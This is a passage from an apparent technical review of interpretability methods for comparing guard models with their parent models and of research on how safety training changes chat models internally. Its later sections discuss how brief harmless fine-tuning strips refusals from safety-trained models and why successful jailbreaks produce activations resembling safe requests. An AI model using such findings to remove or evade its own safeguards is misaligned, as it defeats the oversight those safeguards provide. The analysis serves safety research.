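The baseline determines what the attributions explain. If the baseline replaces the whole prompt with zero vectors, much of the total attribution may go to the policy and the format markers, because removing them changes the output too. For a guard model, it makes more sense to keep the template and policy and replace only the conversation with padding or a harmless message of the same length.

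Even with the same baseline, the totals for a guard and its parent will usually differ. Suppose the parent's score rises from −1 to 1 and the guard's from −3 to 7, and the word "kill" receives 0.5 in the parent and 2.5 in the guard. Its attribution is five times larger in the guard, but its share of the total is 25% in both. Comparing only the raw values would suggest that the guard relies more on "kill", relative to other words, than the parent does.

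### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal component by replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another. Say a researcher wants to know how a guard distinguishes "How do I kill a Python process?" from "How do I kill a business rival?" Let d be the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", and suppose d is −3 for the first question and 4 for the second.

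The researcher runs the guard on the harmful question and saves its activations, then runs it on the harmless question, replacing one attention head's output at one position with the saved output. If d rises from −3 to −1.25, that head accounts for a quarter of the gap of 7. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

Copying from the harmless run into the harmful one instead tests whether the head is necessary for the verdict. A head may have a large effect in the first test but little effect in the second because another head carries the same signal.

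These two questions differ in content, so patching finds components that carry information about content. To find the components that process the policy, the researcher would keep the question fixed and change the list of forbidden categories.

Researchers can also patch an edge, the connection between two components. This changes what the later component receives from the earlier one, but not what other components receive. Edges are particularly relevant to guards because guard training might connect existing features in new ways without changing which components take part.

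Patching every edge separately would take too long. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which makes about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂d/∂v,

where u and u′ are the first component's outputs in the two runs and ∂d/∂v is the gradient with respect to the second component's input.

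The estimate assumes that d changes linearly with the activation. The EAP-IG variant reduces the resulting error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used five points. EAP-IG also works when researchers replace d with the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original run. The basic method would then give every edge a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum in the original run and its gradient there is zero.

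The edges with the highest scores form a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers keep the circuit's activations from one run and replace all the others with those from the other run. The circuit's faithfulness is

(d with the circuit kept − d with nothing kept) / (d with everything kept − d with nothing kept).

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole difference between the two runs. Values above 1 are possible if the omitted edges reduce that difference in the full model.

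*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole components in four models. Averaged over circuit sizes, the edge method, EAP-IG, had a faithfulness of 0.915 to 0.971, and the equivalent method for whole components had 0.602 to 0.714.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or feed-forward step can handle many unrelated features, so knowing that it matters may not reveal what it computes. Attribution graphs use smaller units, the features of a cross-layer transcoder. This network learns to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using a sparse dictionary of features like an SAE's, and each feature can write to all later layers. The graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, plus error nodes for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each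 edge is the direct contribution of one node to another.

Tracing the edges back from an output gives each feature's influence on it. If feature A supplies 40% of a logit's input and feature B supplies half of A's input, B has an influence of 20% along that path. B's total influence is the sum over all paths from B to the logit.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used these graphs to compare two related models. They edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to change a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs for both models with the same transcoder, trained only on the original model, so that each feature could be matched across the two graphs.

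The raw comparison overstated the change. Across 500 edits, features that counted as newly active made up 94.4% of the edited model's graph. Friedman and Song then measured how far features moved on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect, and discarded any change smaller than the 99th percentile of those movements, which left 14.0%. A comparison of a guard with its parent would need a similar threshold, but it is harder to find prompts that guard training should not affect.

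When the original transcoder was used on the edited model, the replacement score also fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. This score measures how much of the influence runs through features rather than error nodes. It hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Part of the change that the graphs were supposed to show was therefore in the error nodes, and retraining the transcoder on the edited model did not restore the score.

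Guard training changes much more than one fact, so the loss could be larger. ShieldGemma 2B has the same architecture as Gemma 2 2B, so a useful first step would be to run this transcoder on ShieldGemma's moderation prompts and check the replacement score.

Friedman and Song also tested whether the features they found affect the output, by patching them into the original model for 24 edits. The top 5% of newly active features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen for their influence in the edited model's graph. The two ways of choosing features worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer (reductions of 42.4 and 41.3). Comparing the graphs was therefore better than using a single graph for finding what the edit had added, but little better for finding what the original model had used.

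### Explaining the same quantity in both models

Friedman and Song measured features' influence on the output "Paris" in the original model and on "Rome" in the edited one. Some features' influence may therefore have changed only because the measured output was different. Comparing a guard with its parent presents the same problem, because the two models usually produce different outputs for the same text.

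For the guard, d is the natural quantity to explain because it determines the verdict. The parent also has logits for "unsafe" and "safe", but the difference between them may have little effect on its output. Suppose it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0002 and "safe" a probability of 0.0004. Then d is ln(0.0002/0.0004), or −0.69, and any attribution method can divide this among the tokens. But 99.94% of the probability is on other words, such as the start of a refusal or the next word of the user's story, so the attributions would explain why one unlikely word is slightly more likely than another.

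Explaining each model's own most likely output would not help, because the guard's attributions would explain a verdict while the base model's might explain a refusal. The change of task alone could then make the attributions differ. Three other options are better, but each has its own bias.

A researcher can give both models the guard's full template and compute attributions for d in each. The inputs are then identical, so any difference in the attributions comes from the weights. This should work best with an instruction-tuned parent, which can already answer a yes-or-no question about a policy. A parent that has only been pretrained may ignore the instruction, as the untuned Llama 2 7B's malformed outputs suggest. In that case, the differences also reflect what the guard has learned about following the template, so the comparison exaggerates how much its detection of harm has changed.

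A few-shot prompt, which puts labelled examples before the test text, can make the parent answer with the two verdict words. But the parent may then choose its answer by comparing the text with the examples or by repeating the last label, and the guard doesn't need to do either. Adding the examples to the guard's prompt as well would give the guard a format it wasn't trained on.

Examples can also make a model much worse at a task. In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prompted models to solve maths problems safely, then added two worked examples to the prompt. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 4.1% for Qwen2-Math 7B and from 91.8% to 85.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama maths model. Researchers using this approach should therefore check that the parent classifies texts accurately before they interpret its attributions.

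The third option is to train a linear probe for harm on one layer and compute attributions for its score in both models, so the base model doesn't have to produce a verdict. However, these attributions leave out everything after the probed layer, so they miss changes in how the model uses the information. For example, a shared probe would show no change in guard A from the earlier example, because only its readout differs from the base model's. Fitting a separate probe to each model has another problem: the two probes may detect different properties of the training texts.

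Using the same template tends to overstate the change in harm detection and using a probe tends to understate it, so a change that appears with both is more convincing than one that appears only with the template.

### Circuits before and after instruction tuning

Owusu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions, which both pretrained and instruction-tuned models can answer. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B (the parent of Llama Guard 3 8B) and the instruction-tuned version of each, but no guard models.

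Each of the 100 questions had nine possible answers. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a row of X's. The quantity to explain was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the letter for the irrelevant number.

This quantity represented behaviour better in some models than in others. With high numbers, its correlation with the shift in the model's average estimate was 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.18 for the Instruct version. The irrelevant number also changed the quantity about three to six times as much in the instruction-tuned models as in the pretrained ones. Raw attribution scores would therefore tend to be larger after instruction tuning, even if every edge kept the same relative importance.

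Owusu and colleagues compared the top 5% of edges, ranked by EAP-IG. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 64–66% of these edges, whereas two random sets would share about 5%. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the set of edges only slightly more than switching from low to high numbers did.

Edges can appear in both circuits without having the same effect, so Owusu and colleagues also tested whether each circuit worked in the other version of the model. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges. Random circuits of this size scored about zero.

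| Model tested | Number | Model's own circuit | Own circuit for the other number | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
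| Llama 3.1 8B | high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Owusu and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that instruction tuning changes which pathways matter most. The other version's circuit did much worse than the model's own in four of the eight rows. But in the first row for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct it produced almost twice the difference it should have, and in two others it scored slightly higher than the model's own.

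The results are also unstable within a single model. For low numbers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own circuit was only half as faithful as the one found with high numbers. In the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, a low number changed the measured quantity by only 0.12 logits on average, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.41 amounts to about 0.03 logits.

Averaged over all circuit sizes, circuits from the other version had a faithfulness of 0.903 to 0.985, about the same as the models' own circuits. But this average covers everything from an empty circuit to the whole network, so circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer contribute at most 0.05 to it. A failure that affected only small circuits would barely change the average.

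### Circuits when a model learns a new task

Anchoring was already present in the pretrained models. Wang and colleagues instead studied fine-tuning on tasks the original model did badly, which may be closer to making a guard from a model that has only been pretrained. They used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia 1.4B, a small pretrained model, on five kinds of maths problem. With a LoRA rank of 32, accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18.3% to 80.5%.

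The study extracted circuits before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping 5% of the edges each time. On the three tasks in its main analysis, edges entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than components under full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

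Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections, or edges, between components. If guard training did the same, the guard might combine the base model's features in new ways. However, components would seem more stable than edges even if the changes were random, because a component leaves a circuit only when all its edges do. If a component has five edges and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing all five is about 0.2%. Random changes could therefore produce a far larger gap between edge and component turnover than the one Wang and colleagues found.

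A better baseline would be the difference between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint with different prompts. Wang and colleagues ran a similar stability test but did not use it to correct the rates of change.

The circuits before and after fine-tuning also produce different behaviour. Faithfulness was above 70% even before fine-tuning, but the model's accuracy was only 18.3%, so its circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers. Comparing it with the later circuit shows how the model's computation differs between wrong and right answers. The same problem would arise with a base model that cannot yet produce verdicts.

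Wang and colleagues' other experiment gives more reason to think the changed edges matter. They repeated the fine-tuning with a higher LoRA rank in the five layers whose edges had changed most. Average accuracy over five runs was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. They also raised the learning rate in the selected layers but do not state the rate for the random layers, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain.

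### Token attributions after safety training and steering

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested whether safety training can make a chat model base its responses on the consequences of a request instead of its wording. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. They trained one copy on answers with reasoning about consequences, another on answers with general safety reasoning, and a third on answers without reasoning.

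Each test request had a background sentence and a question. The background could be alarming when the question was harmless, or innocent when the question was harmful. Wu and colleagues calculated gradient times input for the first six tokens of each reply and compared the totals for the background and the question. Only the copy trained on consequences gave clearly higher positive attribution to the question. In the other models, attribution was more balanced or negative.

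Wu and colleagues present these results only as heatmaps, and they compute each model's attributions for its own reply. If a model is trained to begin by discussing the consequences of answering, its first few words will depend on the question, whether or not its decision to refuse does. They could have reduced this problem by computing attributions for the same contrast in every model, such as the logit of a word that begins refusals minus the logit of a word that begins answers.

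The models' behaviour also differed less than one might expect from their attributions. The copy trained on consequences refused 53.2% of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds, compared with 55.0% for the copy trained on general safety reasoning. It answered 16.7% of the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds, compared with 19.5% for the other copy.

Basu and colleagues found a shift in attributions without training the model. They steered it by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every layer while it solved maths problems with harmful storylines. They computed the vector from the differences between the model's activations for safe and harmful answers to the same questions. In a maths model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised accuracy from 84.9% to 88.0%.

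According to integrated gradients, the steered model relied more on the numbers in the problem. When steering corrected a wrong answer, the model also relied less on harmful words and the text around them. Basu and colleagues show these shifts only in charts, and they did not check whether reliance on harmful words also fell when the answer stayed wrong. Steering left the weights unchanged, so the shifts cannot come from anything newly learned. A similar difference between a guard's attributions and its parent's would therefore not be enough to show that guard training had added features.

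None of the models that Wang, Wu, Basu and their colleagues analysed was a guard.

### How accurate are token attributions?

Attributions are estimates and can be wrong. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, tested them on conversations in which a user gradually leads a chat model towards an unsafe answer. To find out which turns mattered, they replaced a user's turn with a neutral one and reran the conversation. They counted the turn as evidence if the unsafe score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.25.

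On a subset of the conversations, integrated gradients ranked evidence turns above the others with an average precision of 76.0 out of 100, compared with 83.1 for gradient times input and 91.5 for a model trained for the task. Integrated gradients scored lowest, even below the simpler gradient method, so completeness does not guarantee that a method will find the right evidence. A random ranking would probably have scored much lower, though, because labelled conversations in the full test set had about two evidence turns among nine user turns.

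Subramanian and colleagues also ran a deletion test on two guards, using conversations from another dataset. They deleted 15% of the user's words and checked whether the guard's verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

| Words deleted | Llama Guard 3 (926 conversations) | ShieldGemma 9B (1,029 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked by the trained model | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random | 17.7% | 15.2% |
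| Highest ranked by a list of alarming terms | 7.2% | 7.0% |

The low figures in the last row suggest that these verdicts rarely depended on the alarming terms alone. But the rankings came from a separate model and a word list, so the test does not show how accurate attributions from the guards' own gradients would be.

A deletion test would also help compare a guard with its parent. Researchers could delete the words that each model's attributions rank highest and measure the effect on that model's score. If the deletions changed the guard's score but not the parent's, a difference between the two models' attributions might only mean that the attribution method was less accurate on the parent.

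Both models would have to receive the same texts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B agreed on only 255 of the 1,700 conversations that at least one of them flagged, so analysing each model only on the texts it flags would mix differences between the models with differences between the texts.

### Attributions and representations can change separately

Two models can have similar representations but different attributions, because attributions also depend on how a model uses its activations. Wu and colleagues may have found an example. They trained linear probes to detect whether answering a request would cause harm, using only requests whose wording and consequences matched, then tested them on requests where the two conflicted. A probe that had learned only to detect alarming wording would fail this test. In all the variants, the probes did poorly in the early layers, almost perfectly in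 the middle layers and less well in the later ones. The copy trained on consequences still had different attributions from the rest. Similar probe accuracy does not prove that the representations were identical, but it gives no sign that this copy's attributions changed because it had gained new information.

Representations can also change while attributions stay the same, as in guards A and B. Attributions for the verdict would not reflect changes to activations that the verdict does not depend on, although CKA might detect them.

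Two models can have identical attributions on a text and still compute different functions. For example, one guard might score texts as 2·c·p and another as c + p, where c is 1 if the text contains violence, p is 1 if the policy prohibits it, and each is otherwise 0. When c and p are both 1, both guards give a score of 2, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes 1 to each factor. If the policy changes to allow violence, the first guard's score falls to 0 but the second's falls only to 1. Attributions computed under a single policy therefore may not show whether guard training taught the model to check the text against the policy. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis with the same texts under several policies, including some that make the correct verdict "safe".

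## What safety training changes inside chat models

Few researchers have compared a guard model's internals with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, but many have compared chat models before and after safety training. Their results show what kinds of internal change safety training can cause, although the chat models learned to refuse or avoid harmful text rather than classify it. The results are also relevant to a common argument that safety training must change very little because a short run of further training can undo it.

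### Clusters of safe and unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) taught small transformers an artificial language in which each request combined tasks with some text to perform them on. Whether a request was unsafe depended on the combination. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. (Jain and Lubana also worked on the 2023 wrapper experiments.)

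After instruction tuning, each copy of the model went through one of three kinds of safety training: supervised training on good replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, or unlearning, which rewards the better reply and penalises the worse one. The right reply to every unsafe request was the same token, which stood for a refusal.

To look for clusters, Jain and colleagues calculated

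τ = ‖a − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a − μ_safe‖,

where a is a request's average activation at one layer, and μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the averages over all unsafe and all safe requests. A positive τ means that the request lies closer to the safe average. After safety training, τ was positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised training. A similar pattern appeared when they compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions, using a set of 500 instructions.

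These clusters may reflect the reply more than the request. The averages run from the end of the request into the reply, and all unsafe requests in the artificial language have the same reply, which could make their late activations converge. One direction accounted for about 62% of the spread within the unsafe cluster (measured by singular values), compared with 12% within the safe cluster. The Llama comparisons also include the effects of instruction tuning, which took place between the pretrained and chat versions.

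### The weight change behind the clusters

Jain and colleagues looked for the cause of the clusters mainly in the last two layers. Let W be the first matrix in a feed-forward step before safety training, and ΔW the change that training makes to it. For an incoming activation a, the trained model computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

The added term was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions in which W's output has almost no component.

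Suppose a has two coordinates, subject matter and harm, and W turns (a1, a2) into (a1 + a2, 0). A harmless request with a = (1, 0) and a harmful one with a = (0, 1) both produce (1, 0), so later steps cannot use this output to distinguish them. If safety training adds ΔWa = (0, 3·a2), the harmless request still produces (1, 0), but the harmful one produces (1, 3), where the first coordinate is unchanged and the second now marks harm.

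Jain and colleagues describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. They measured the null space of Wᵀ, which is the set of output directions that W cannot produce. Later weights can still act on those directions, and presumably some do, since the model refuses.

Pointing away from W's outputs is expected even by chance. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so on average at least 71% of a random direction's squared length would lie outside what the matrix can produce. Stronger evidence comes from the small models, where safety training changed the weights in such directions much more than ordinary instruction tuning did.

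The weight change ΔW can affect unsafe requests differently from safe ones only if their activations already differ when they reach it. Safety training therefore seems to have amplified an existing feature or formed a new connection to one. But it also changed the earlier layers, so it might have created the difference itself. Applying ΔW to activations from the model before safety training would help show whether the difference was already there.

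An intervention supports the idea that ΔW causes the refusals. Jain and colleagues replaced W with W + αΔW, and the clusters moved further apart as they raised α from 0 to 1 and beyond. After supervised training, values above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe requests.

Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe requests, and ΔW hardly affected them. Some of this similarity is expected, because a jailbreak counts as successful only if the model answers instead of refusing. A guard model that relied on the same marker for harm would probably still miss these requests.

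Safety training also made the model's top logit less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. It could therefore change the size of gradient-based attributions without changing each word's share of the total.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured the contributions of individual neurons across the network. They applied DPO to four pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, from which Llama Guard 3 8B was fine-tuned, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. Each model then continued 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

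A feed-forward step outputs a sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with one term for each neuron. Each neuron adds its vector v to the residual stream, scaled by its activation m, which depends on the text. According to Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024 that DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few neurons whose vectors promote toxic words.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity on each pretrained model's last layer and picked the 256 neurons whose vectors aligned best with the probe. They then patched the model without DPO by setting these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages. If the earlier account were complete, patching would have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The last two columns below give the reduction from patching as a share of DPO's reduction.

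| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Patching 256 toxic neurons | Patching four neuron groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The feed-forward neurons whose contribution to the toxicity direction fell under DPO form four groups, because a neuron's vector can point towards or away from toxicity and its activation before DPO can be positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations. Llama 3.1 8B has about 61,000 of these whose contribution fell, but patching them all lowered toxicity only from 0.496 to 0.488.

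These four groups are a way of sorting neurons and may not be separate mechanisms. If DPO had changed every activation at random, the contributions of about half the neurons would have fallen, and the actual share was 52% to 58%. Patching only those neurons leaves out the ones whose contributions rose, which is probably why it can outperform DPO itself. Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence for their conclusion that a few toxic neurons cannot account for the drop.

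Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each also lowered toxicity, without any training. In Llama 3.1 8B, this matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241, but it lowered a measure of text quality from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221. A pretrained model can therefore write less toxic text without any new features, but this does not prove that DPO added none.

DPO's changes were small but widespread. Most neurons' activations moved by an average of 0.66% in Llama 3.1 8B and 16.71% in Mistral 7B. An analysis limited to a few strongly changed neurons would have missed most of the effect. However, the study concerns the text a model writes, while a guard has to recognise harm in someone else's text. Suppressing toxic words in its own output would not help a guard do that.

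### Six training methods compared

Preference training does not always make preferred and rejected answers easier to tell apart in a model's internal representations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three models, using LoRA and a general dataset of preferred and rejected answers. DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of answers, KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning. At each layer, the researchers used a linear probe to distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer.

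| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen3 4B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO raised accuracy in all three models. DPO and ORPO lowered it in two and made almost no difference in SmolLM3. Sinha and colleagues suggest that DPO rotated features shared with the starting model while ORPO weakened them. This interpretation is less certain than the probe results because it relies on crosscoders in which 94% to 97% of the latents were inactive by the end of training.

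Some of KTO's lead in the probe results could come from the test data. Sinha and colleagues tested each method on answers from the version of the dataset that matched its training, and KTO's version lists answers singly instead of in pairs. Running every probe on the same answer pairs would show how much of the lead comes from this difference.

Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to behaviour. After ORPO, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, but its probe accuracy fell by only 5.8 percentage points. KTO raised the same model's probe accuracy by 11.4 points but left its benchmark score almost unchanged, at 6.31. None of these models was trained specifically for safety, and all three had undergone earlier post-training, so the study mainly shows that the effect on separability depends on the method and the starting model.

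### The argument from easy removal

Safety training often fails to survive further fine-tuning, which has encouraged the view that it was superficial to begin with. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A little further training, even on harmless data, makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests again.
2. So little training can make only a small change inside the model.
3. That change reverses what safety training did.
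4. A small change can reverse only another small change.
5. Therefore, safety training changed little inside the model.

The opening claim is well supported, at least for full fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two copies of it that had first received extra safety training. Each was trained on 100 harmless examples for about 25 steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered.

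| Safety training | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| 256 extra examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| About 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

The last column is a problem for the argument. The copy with 10,000 extra examples had the same safety training in both experiments, yet it answered 59.6% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 11.0% after LoRA. How easily safety training can be removed therefore depends on the later training too, including its learning rate and batch size, which also differed between the two experiments.

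Full fine-tuning for 25 steps reduced the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe the general damage as mild compared with the loss of safety, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct did fall less, from 74.3% to 69.7%. But Llama's loss of nearly 14 points suggests that the short run disturbed much more than refusal.

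### Is the safety training reversed or bypassed?

Another assumption in the argument is that further training reverses safety training. Guo and colleagues instead argue that the model still represents harm, but fine-tuning disrupts the routing from that representation to a refusal.

They used a logit lens to examine the copy trained with 10,000 extra safety examples. A logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to activations from an earlier layer, to show which words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at that layer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the logits for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the logits for words that begin an answer rose earlier and higher, so the model answered. Some of the mechanism for refusing evidently survived, although a logit lens tracks refusal words rather than harm itself.

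Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the model that still refused into the one that no longer did. Copying the final layer's activation at the position that produces the first word restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. Only the final normalisation and output matrix come after that point, so this result was almost guaranteed and does not show that the disruption began in the final layer.

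After the harmless fine-tuning, the probability of a refusal also became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in the weights of the last layer's feed-forward step, compared with 1.2 times for answers to a science quiz. The lost refusals could have caused some of this increase, rather than resulted from it. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the square of this gradient rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. This effect would not explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the late layers may still have a special role.

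Refusals also came back quickly. Training on ten safety examples reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to 0%, and starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced it from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the representation of harm, since ten examples would otherwise have had to rebuild it. But both remedies could also work without it, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse more in general, and a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Testing both remedies on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the model still distinguished these from harmful ones.

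*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmful fine-tuning simply reverses safety training. If it did, the two weight changes would share their main directions, with opposite signs. In five Llama and Qwen models, the paper compared the weight change between a pretrained model and its aligned version with the changes from fine-tuning the aligned version on harmful answers or on maths problems. All the changes overlapped more than chance would predict, but the two from fine-tuning on harmful answers and on maths overlapped most.

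Ponkshe and colleagues also kept only the parts of the changes from later training that lay along the main directions of alignment. This preserved more of the new maths ability than keeping the same number of random directions, but also more of the new harmfulness. When they instead removed those directions after training on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, both shrank together. These directions seem to strongly influence behaviour in general. The results count against the view that safety training adds a separate component that later training removes.

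However, they go too far in concluding that safety is not linearly separable. Their activation test compared the directions that accounted for most of the activations' size on maths problems with those on harmful prompts. As with CKA, a small harm signal could separate the two sets of texts without noticeably affecting the comparison. Shared main directions are therefore compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues found and with accurate linear probes for harm.

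### Why ease of removal does not measure depth

The argument fails in a simplified model. Suppose a chat model computes a harm signal s over many layers, multiplies it by a factor g, and refuses when g·s is greater than 1. For harmful requests s = 1, and after safety training g = 2. If further training lowers g by 0.1 per step, the model stops refusing after ten steps, but it still computes s as before.

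Safety training might have created the harm signal s by changing millions of weights, or the pretrained model might already have computed s, so that training only had to set the weight g. Removing refusals takes ten steps in both cases. If training had instead set g to 30, removal would take 290 steps, even if g were the only weight that training changed. How easily refusals can be removed therefore depends on the weakest link between the harm signal and the reply, not on how much of the computation before that link was created by training.

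The speed of recovery is more informative, provided there is a control model that never had the ability, as in the 2023 wrapper experiments. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. One copy of the model had originally received 256, but nobody established that it needed that many. A fairer comparison would be to use the same ten examples to fine-tune a model that had no safety training.

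Hossain and colleagues found that the guard model Granite Guardian stopped refusing after training on harmless data, but this result alone doesn't show how much guard training had changed the model.

### What carries over to guards

The chat-model studies make it plausible that guard training can change behaviour substantially by connecting or amplifying features the parent model already has, but they do not show how often this happens. Most guards are trained with supervised cross-entropy, so the closest parallel is Jain and colleagues' supervised safety training, which separated the clusters less than DPO or unlearning did. How far the parallel holds depends on three differences between guards and chat models. None of these studies tested a guard, so the discussion of these differences below is inference.

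A guard model has to link a harm signal to a label, but unlike a chat model, it doesn't have to withhold answers or balance refusing against being helpful. This makes a large internal change less likely if the parent model already represents the distinctions in the guard's policy. A larger change is more likely if the policy is unfamiliar or the training data includes jailbreaks whose activations look safe in the parent, because learning a new mapping from existing representations to labels may not be enough.

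A guard also outputs only a short verdict. Because that verdict can depend on a single direction in the final vector, and training doesn't have to shape a long refusal, a large change across the whole network is less likely. The late activations at the verdict position could still change a great deal. In the artificial language, unsafe requests all had the same reply, and their activations spread mainly along one direction. A guard gives the same few labels to all texts, so its activations for safe texts and for unsafe texts might each become similarly uniform. Comparing activations only at the verdict position could therefore exaggerate how much guard training changed the model's processing of the text.

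A guard no longer needs most of the general abilities of the model it was trained from, which makes a larger change more likely, especially in long training runs. Yang and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed the neurons' vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.99, and suggest that this is because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Ordinary cross-entropy training on verdicts has no such penalty, so the vectors can drift further, although LoRA or a low learning rate can still limit this.

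Even a short run may allow considerable drift. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most steps, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This product is 0.001 for Llama Guard (500 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁶) and 0.00125 for Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning (about 25 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵). If both runs used Adam or a similar optimiser and kept their learning rates constant, Llama Guard's weights could have moved about as far as those of the chat model that lost nearly 14 points on MMLU.

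## Finding the differences between two checkpoints

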